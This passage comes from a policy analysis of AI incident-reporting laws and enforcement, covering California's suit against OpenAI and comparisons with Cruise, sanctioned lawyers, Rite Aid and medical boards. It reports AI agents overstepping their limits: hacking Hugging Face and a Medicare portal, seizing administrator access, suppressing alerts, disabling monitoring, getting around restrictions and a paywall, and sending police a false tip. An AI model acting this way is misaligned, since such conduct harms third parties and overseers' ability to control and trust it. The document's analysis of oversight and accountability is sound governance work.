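For high-risk systems, Article 99 leaves much of the detail to the member states, whose penalties may include warnings and non-monetary measures. The milder sanctions that companies face could therefore differ between countries.

The American laws have fewer steps. All three require the court to set the penalty according to the severity of the violation, and New York and Illinois triple the maximum after the first violation. None of their penalty clauses includes a formal warning, a suspension or an order to withdraw a model. An attorney general can warn a developer informally, but the next step is a lawsuit over a sum that a large developer can easily afford.

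From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the state's law. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Illinois provision works as a register because the agency has no power to reject or revoke a filing on the grounds that a model is unsafe. The penalty for not filing in Illinois is $1,000 a day, which would take nearly three years to reach $1 million.

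New York opened its registration portal on November 10, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A state spokesperson declined to give specifics when asked what would happen to developers that failed to register, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports.

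None of the four laws sets a fine for a developer's employees or executives. The Illinois audit comes closest to addressing individual responsibility, since it must examine whether the company has put named senior people in charge of its controls and given them the power to do that job. If those people fail to do it, the company pays the fine.

### Whether the July 2026 incident was reportable

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) contrasts that conclusion with Governor Gavin Newsom's description of the law as cutting-edge.

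The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which is essentially the same in all three states and has four branches:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. That means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion.
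- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but the third branch doesn't apply because nobody was hurt. The attack resembled the types of event that the statutes count as catastrophic risks, which include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But its scale was far too small to qualify, since Hugging Face found only unauthorized access to some datasets and credentials.

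The fourth branch fits best because it is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deceit, so the exception for tests may not have applied. But a prosecutor would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just getting past its defenses, and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about both points. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

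OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and went public the next day. If the incident had been reportable, the deadline would have been August 4 in California and July 23 under a 72-hour rule, so OpenAI could easily have met either one.

Reporting deadlines would matter more in cases like one in Australia. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

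The incident changed some positions in California. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, a tougher bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

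California's first annual incident report is due from January 1, 2027. SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish only anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the state keeps to its reading of the definition, the first report may cover very few incidents. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029.

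OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta find the position unclear, because the attack caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Because OpenAI reported anyway, nobody had to settle the question, and a developer that didn't want to report a similar incident could still dispute whether it had to.

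### Gaps in the reporting duties

The American and European definitions share a basic gap in that they mostly cover only events that have already caused harm. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* describes it as odd that a law that otherwise regulates risks defines a serious incident as something that has already happened. It also notes confusion over whether an incident involves an AI model or a system built on one. Article 55 applies to developers of models, but the Act defines a serious incident as a failure of a system.

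The AI Office can still learn of near misses through serious incident reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that when a developer of a general-purpose model reports a serious incident, it should include any patterns it has noticed that could be connected, such as data on near misses. The regulator would thus learn of the earlier warnings only after the harm had occurred, but the warnings at OpenAI in May and June, for example, were most useful before the break-in.

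GovAI wants the duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already do some of this. Their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. But an internal incident must meet the same high threshold of harm as any other. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so an escape by an unreleased model could fall outside it, even though developers often test such models before they have finished building their safeguards.

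A report also contains only what the developer knows and chooses to include. The three states require only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement". GovAI therefore recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither California nor the EU required an independent investigation after the Hugging Face attack, and GovAI notes that the limited scope of the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

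GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must keep, because investigators need evidence, such as records of what OpenAI's staff understood about the June 27 alert. It recommends better ways to trace agents to their developers, which would have helped Hugging Face.

Another GovAI proposal is that after a report, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, someone would check that they had done so, and other developers would learn the lessons. SB 53 requires none of these steps. The office that receives reports must review each one from a developer, but the reporting section gives it no power to demand repairs, and other companies may see only the anonymized annual summary.

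All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. This should make companies more willing to report, because reporting doesn't automatically bring the bad publicity that can lead them to stay silent. The protection is incomplete, because Illinois sends every report to both its emergency agency and the attorney general, who is the official who sues. None of the three penalty clauses guarantees a lower fine for a developer that reports promptly.

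Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states. Hugging Face could have filed such a report before it knew who had attacked it, but the agencies only have to review reports from developers.

### The case against wider duties

Even in its narrow form, SB 53 had opponents in business. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright, while two technology associations and California's Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it.

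A wider duty could produce more reports than regulators can review. If every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, a test with as many agents as OpenAI's could generate hundreds of reports, and a small state office might overlook an important one. Ziosi lists the sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages risks for years.

Reports can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape. The state laws address this risk by requiring or allowing officials to consider cybersecurity and trade secrets before passing reports on. A duty to report near misses might also lead developers to look for fewer of them. A company that doesn't monitor its tests has little to report, so a badly designed duty could punish the companies that monitor most closely.

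Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which can afford compliance staff, but different deadlines and definitions take up engineers' time during an emergency. Regulators can reduce this burden by accepting short initial reports. According to the guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, Article 73 lets a developer file an incomplete report first and complete it later. The state laws similarly allow amended reports.

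These objections apply mainly to requiring a full report of every near miss. A much narrower extension would cover any case in which a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. It would also have covered the test by an outside laboratory in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies, which Google disclosed almost two months later and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. So few reports would hardly have overwhelmed an agency. For near misses inside a developer's own systems, it might be enough for the developer to report a regular count, with full reports only for the most serious.

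### Federal proposals and the future of the state laws

At the end of November 2026, no US federal law clearly required developers to report AI breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. But the White House had begun to act as if one did. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had been unable to load a practice version of a government form, so it found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

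The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The accord that leading developers signed with the White House in September is also voluntary. Companies may follow an order to disclose immediately while they want the government's goodwill, but a company that ignored it would violate no clear statutory duty.

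A federal bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, one of several in autumn 2026, would impose daily penalties. These suit a company that gains by stalling, because each day of delay increases what it owes. But to outweigh a head start worth $10 million a week, the penalty would have to exceed $1.4 million a day, even if the company were certain to pay. Illinois charges $1,000 a day for a missing registration, which is less than a thousandth of that amount.

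Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, and voter surveys suggest that concerns about AI and data centers contributed, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* article.

A federal law could also preempt the state laws, either by replacing them or by barring states from enforcing them. Developers would gain a single set of rules and deadlines, but the benefit to the public would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. If Congress created no reporting duty of its own, developers would no longer have to meet the few duties they now have, and the Illinois audits would end before the first one took place.

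The states already offer a milder alternative to preemption. Each of the three laws lets officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, but it violates the state law if it fails to meet that standard. New York also requires copies of the federal reports, and Illinois requires the federal standard to include independent audits. Because guidance documents qualify, a state could apply its fines to federal practices that are otherwise voluntary, provided they were strict enough. Preemption would remove that option unless Congress chose to keep it.

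## What enforcers have done: cases against AI developers and deployers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and named two laws much older than SB 53 on the front of the complaint. That case has only just begun. Enforcers have imposed most of their penalties for careless use of AI on deployers, including a robotaxi company and many lawyers.

### California's case against OpenAI

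Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026, about two months after the attack. At the end of that month, the California Attorney General's Office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the problem had grown well beyond Hugging Face. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations that its models had misbehaved, in some cases getting past security controls or possibly disrupting a service.

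California sued OpenAI on November 16, less than four months after the company disclosed the attack. The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring while assuring the public that it had both, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The California Attorney General blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. In another incident, a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own published finding from October that agents in internal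 use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California's narrow reporting duty hadn't brought these incidents to light. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, because an agent that reads one forbidden web page and an agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems might each count once. A lab that monitors its tests closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the figure can't show whether OpenAI is more careless than its rivals.

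Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the rest, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other and ask a judge to enforce the demand. The staff records from June 27 might be disclosed this way.

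OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehavior, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

Other labs have had similar incidents, but that may not help OpenAI much in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a classic US negligence case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tugs had no working radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could reason the same way about running hacking tests without the available monitors. However, the laws Bonta chose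 don't require him to prove negligence.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations mention SB 53.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
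|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A broken safety framework, a false statement about catastrophic risk, or a missing document or report | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation | None |
| Court orders | None in the penalty clause | Orders to stop a practice and return money | Orders to remove the danger |

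SB 53 did not fit the case well. State officials had already concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, and according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the statute excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could still have argued that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, but it would have had to match each failure to a promise OpenAI had written. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement is misleading if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone.

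California courts let the attorney general treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the older law, so a violation of the newer law, SB 53, could probably support the same suit.

If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 under the Unfair Competition Law and, assuming every incident broke the framework, $80 million under SB 53. The state may have given up less than that difference, because its case is also about misleading the public, and courts have sometimes counted misleading statements by the thousand. In California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to $344 million, which an appeals court later cut to about $302 million.

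OpenAI's assurances about safety could have reached millions of Californians. If a judge counted 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $250 million, about 250 times what SB 53 allows for a single violation. A judge might count far fewer, since most ChatGPT users have never read a page about how OpenAI tests its models. The judge can also consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and how much the company is worth, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

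The court orders may matter more than the money. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the risky practices. A judge could, for example, require monitors on every hacking test and punish OpenAI for contempt if it ran one without them. SB 53 has no comparable step above its fine.

Broad laws create uncertainty. A public nuisance claim gives a developer little idea beforehand of which precautions it must take, and such cases can last for decades. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, other California cities and counties joined, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. The Johnson & Johnson case took nearly seven years from filing to the end of the appeals, and OpenAI will presumably be testing very different models after that long.

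Four days before Bonta sued for the state under the Unfair Competition Law, a group of nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs can win court orders under the law, but only public officials can collect civil penalties.

The California attorney general's office also had some influence over OpenAI before SB 53 took effect. In October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring its business, the office secured concessions meant to ensure that the company would prioritize safety, according to its statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A year later, the office was alleging that OpenAI had failed to prioritize safety.

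### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026. These accusations are the closest the law has come to being tested.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

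OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that tests and its own experts had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

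Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could hardly be sure the new one lacked that ability. Even if the documents were ambiguous, it argued, OpenAI should have settled their meaning before releasing the model.

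OpenAI's reading may be right, but the dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. If a company can clarify an ambiguous promise the same week it releases the model concerned, the promise gives the public little protection. A regulator could require that clarifications apply only to later models.

The September accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

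OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had tested the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. It called the older document the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. That answers part of the complaint, but the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had made widely known.

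OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, which would leave a dispute about publication. If it didn't assign them, the breach looks fairly clear. The maximum penalty again depends on how violations are counted. Counting each release as one violation gives three violations and a maximum of $3 million, while counting each release's four missing tiers separately gives twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million.

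Officials have said very little. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty under SB 53 has become public since then, and it is now ten months after the first accusation. Silence is normal during an investigation, but it leaves other developers unsure whether they have to follow their frameworks exactly.

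### Inquiries that have not led to penalties

On September 30, the day before Bonta announced his subpoena, news outlets reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally has to obtain an order that sets conditions on the company, and can then seek a fine if the company breaks them.

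In Europe, the Commission has announced no fine since its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first requests for information.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint also mentions a case in which Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

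Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. No regulator has announced a fine or other penalty over these incidents. The White House demanded immediate disclosure in future, and the nonprofits named Anthropic in their lawsuit, but the only restriction so far is the one Anthropic imposed on itself. A stricter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped in Philadelphia, because California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that notices nothing for two months hasn't missed the deadline.

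Several other states have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT does to its users. Florida was the first, in June, and its ten counts include negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities, a rare attempt by a state to hold an AI executive personally liable.

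Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. The states coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. These suits allege that ChatGPT harmed children and gave dangerous medical advice, among other things. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. None of the nine suits has yet produced a penalty.

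### Cruise

The fullest example of graduated sanctions for an AI safety lapse is the case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, from a few years ago. Cruise was both a developer and a deployer, since it built a driving system and used it to run robotaxis in San Francisco and other cities. It needed permits from two California agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles for the vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission for the passenger service.

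In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles could have suspended Cruise's permits, but instead it asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

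Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day but didn't describe it. They later said they had played the full video and expected it to need no explanation. The department said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

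The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension was indefinite, but Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. The utilities commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city, although California's orders did not apply in Texas or Arizona.

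Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders and laid off about a quarter of its workforce. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but it didn't conclude that the company had set out to deceive them.

The fines arrived last. In June 2024 the utilities commission approved a settlement of $112,500. In September 2024 the federal regulator imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, along with a corrective action plan and extra reporting for at least two years. (There was also a criminal case. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and paid $500,000 under an agreement that deferred prosecution.)

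The two civil fines totaled about $1.6 million, less than a five-thousandth of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in its home city, and the publicity made it hard to continue elsewhere. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed, but Cruise was losing a great deal of money anyway and might not have survived even without the crash.

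Both fines punished Cruise for what it told officials, not for how its car drove. This made the cases fairly easy to prove, because officials only had to compare Cruise's reports with the video. An agency would have needed a standard for what careful software does after a collision that another driver started to fine Cruise for the driving. AI developers' incident reports could make violations similarly easy to prove, but only where the law requires a report.

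### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Courts have punished careless use of AI more often than any regulator has. In nearly every case, a lawyer asked a chatbot for legal precedents and included fabricated ones in a filing without checking them.

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. The passenger's lawyers submitted a filing that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, the passenger's lawyers defended them and produced what they said were copies. Less than four months after the filing, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. The judge didn't object to using AI for research, but said that lawyers must check what they file. The judge found bad faith because the lawyers had stood by the fake cases after others questioned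 them.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on AI-invented material. By late 2025 it listed more than 500 decisions from around the world, with several new ones arriving each day. At three a day, the total would now be above 1,500. Many of the offenders were representing themselves, and judges often let them off with a warning.

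Courts have mostly fined lawyers between $1,000 and $10,000. A federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers a total of $5,000 in February 2025, and a California appeals court fined one lawyer $10,000 that September for a brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. Larger sums usually compensate the other side for wasted work. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay about $31,000, mostly for the opponent's costs.

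Judges can also impose heavier sanctions. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which can suspend a license. She also made them show the order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in their other cases. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers, because there were so many earlier cases to cite. She did not sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and investigated promptly.

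That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the number of lawyers using chatbots also grew quickly during those years and opponents learned to look for invented citations. The share of those lawyers who were careless could have fallen while the number of cases rose. But it's reasonable to think a $5,000 fine worries a lawyer less than having to show every client a reprimand.

Lawyers' licenses have been at stake in a few cases. In November 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served and the rest on probation. He had filed invented citations and then blamed an intern when the judge asked about them. As in *Mata*, lying about the lapse made it much worse.

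These cases meet all the conditions for enforcement more easily than most. Court rules already require lawyers to vouch for what they sign. Opposing counsel is paid to look for errors and can check a citation in minutes, the signature shows who is responsible, and the judge can impose a penalty without starting a new case. Most lawyers also fear a reprimand or referral to the bar more than the fine. The chatbot companies haven't been part of these proceedings because the duty to check belongs to the lawyer.

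### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more common in Black and Asian neighborhoods. Employees acting on the alerts followed customers, accused them in front of their families or called the police. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

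Rite Aid bought the technology from outside vendors, and the FTC faulted the chain for how it used the system. Rite Aid hadn't asked how accurate the system was before installing it, loaded it with poor-quality photos, barely trained its staff, and didn't keep track of false alarms. These are ordinary failures of care that any deployer could avoid without understanding how the software works.

In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement that barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid used a similar system again, it would have to test the system for errors and tell customers about it.

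Rite Aid paid no fine, even though the FTC also accused it of violating an earlier data security order. It was in bankruptcy by then, so its creditors would have borne most of any fine. A ban worked better on a company with no money to lose, for much the same reason that Shavell favors rules over damages for judgment-proof firms. But the ban came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, and the company closed its last stores in 2025, less than halfway through the ban.

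### Who was punished, and how soon

| Case | Who faced it | Time taken | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, state permits | Developer and deployer | 22 days after the crash | Suspension |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Two lawyers and their firm | Under 4 months after the filing | $5,000 |
| Cruise, utilities commission | Developer and deployer | Over 8 months after the crash | $112,500 |
| Cruise, federal regulator | Developer and deployer | 12 months after the crash | $1.5 million |
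| Rite Aid | Deployer | Over 3 years after it stopped using the system | Five-year ban, no fine |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Developer | Filed under 4 months after disclosure | Pending |
| Midas Project's first accusation | Developer | 10 months and counting | No public penalty |
| Anthropic's October disclosure | Developer | 2 months and counting | No public penalty |

The fastest sanctions came from bodies that already had authority over the offender. The motor vehicle department could suspend a permit it had issued, and a judge could fine a lawyer appearing in court. No agency has issued OpenAI or Anthropic a permit to train or test models, so an enforcer must first persuade a court that they broke the law. Timing also explains part of the difference, since most of the AI labs' incidents only became public in the second half of 2026. Cruise hadn't paid any fines at the same stage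 either.

Most sanctions fell on organizations, but lawyers were usually punished personally, probably more because they hold licenses and sign their filings than because they were more to blame. At Cruise, the company paid the fines, and the people who met with regulators at most lost their jobs.

We know about these cases because something made them public, such as a badly injured pedestrian or an opponent who looked up a citation. Regulators also settle matters with private warnings, which rarely make the news, so these cases can't show what share of lapses enforcers catch, which is the p in Becker's formula. They also can't show whether the penalties made anyone more careful. Cruise closed before it had run driverless taxis under its corrective plan for long enough to judge, and Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition before the FTC banned it from doing so. To estimate p, an agency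 would have to inspect companies at random, including those nobody had complained about.

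## Disciplinary records in medicine

The inspector general's office of the US health department has carried out something close to a random inspection of medicine. It looked for signs of harm in the October 2008 records of a nationally representative sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. The results, published in 2010, implied that about 134,000 Medicare patients had suffered an adverse event in hospital that month. About 59,000 of these events were preventable, and nearly half of those involved substandard care. At that rate, there would be more than 300,000 preventable events involving substandard care a year.

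State medical boards license doctors and can revoke their licenses. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, lists 1,196 serious actions in 2023 for all reasons combined. Even if each action had punished substandard care of a different Medicare patient, boards would have acted on fewer than one in 250 cases of such care. The comparison is rough, since the years differ, one doctor may harm several patients, and hospital errors often involve a whole team. Boards also leave most ordinary mistakes to hospitals and malpractice suits. Still, a careless doctor's chance of facing a serious sanction looks very low, even though doctors have licenses, written records and patients who can complain.

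### From complaint to outcome

Suppose a doctor lets an AI tool draft her notes and signs one without reading it. The note gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner, a nurse follows it, and the patient bleeds. The patient's daughter complains to the state medical board.

Most cases start with a complaint like this, because boards rarely look for violations themselves. A medical consultant reads the complaint and judges whether it describes improper care. If it does, investigators ask for the patient's records, interview witnesses and demand documents. Here they would want both the AI tool's draft and the signed note, to see whether the doctor had changed anything. The consultant or a panel made up mostly of doctors then decides whether to pursue the case.

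The board can drop the case, send the doctor a private letter, or bring formal charges. After charges, lawyers for the two sides usually negotiate a settlement, which the board must approve. Settlements save time and money, but they often include little detail about what the doctor did. If the talks fail, the case goes to a hearing that resembles a trial. Most states require the board's lawyer to show that a violation was more likely than not, while others require "clear and convincing" evidence. In some states an administrative judge hears the case first and proposes a decision, but the board makes the final one. The doctor can appeal to a court. If patients are in immediate danger, most boards can suspend the license before the hearing.

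| Outcome | What happens to the doctor | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of concern | Receives a private warning | The lapse was minor or the evidence is weak |
| Reprimand | Keeps an unrestricted license but has a public record | The doctor is competent despite the lapse |
| Fine | Pays money, sometimes on top of another sanction | The doctor broke a clear rule, such as a deadline |
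| Probation | Works under conditions, such as training or a monitor who reviews patient records | The doctor is safe only under those conditions |
| Suspension | Stops work for a time | The doctor isn't safe now but could become so |
| Revocation | Loses the license | The doctor is unlikely ever to be safe |

The reasons given for reprimand, probation, suspension and revocation come from *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024), which found that neither medical boards nor scholars had worked out a theory of when to use each sanction. Revocation isn't always final. Tennessee's board revoked the license of an obstetrician who had apparently traded drugs for sex with 11 patients, and reinstated him the following year.

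The doctor with the unread note would probably get a letter or a reprimand. If investigators found 20 unread notes, probation with a monitor would make more sense.

Nationally, only about 2% of complaints against doctors lead to public discipline, and private actions outnumber public ones by about eight to one. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,938 new cases, the most ever, for about 65,000 licensees. Substandard care was the main allegation in over half of them. The process is also slow. A journalist found that Florida's board took 434 days on average to resolve a case.

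### The national counts

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), to which all the state boards belong, runs a data center that gathers licensing records and disciplinary actions from across the country. About 0.5% of doctors face some board action each year, according to *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*

Oshel and Steinbrook counted only serious actions, meaning those that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practice, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. They left out probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable. Serious actions fell from 1,489 in 2017 to 1,196 in 2023, while the number of licensed doctors grew. They averaged 0.81 a year per 1,000 licensees from 2021 to 2023, based on the FSMB's license counts.

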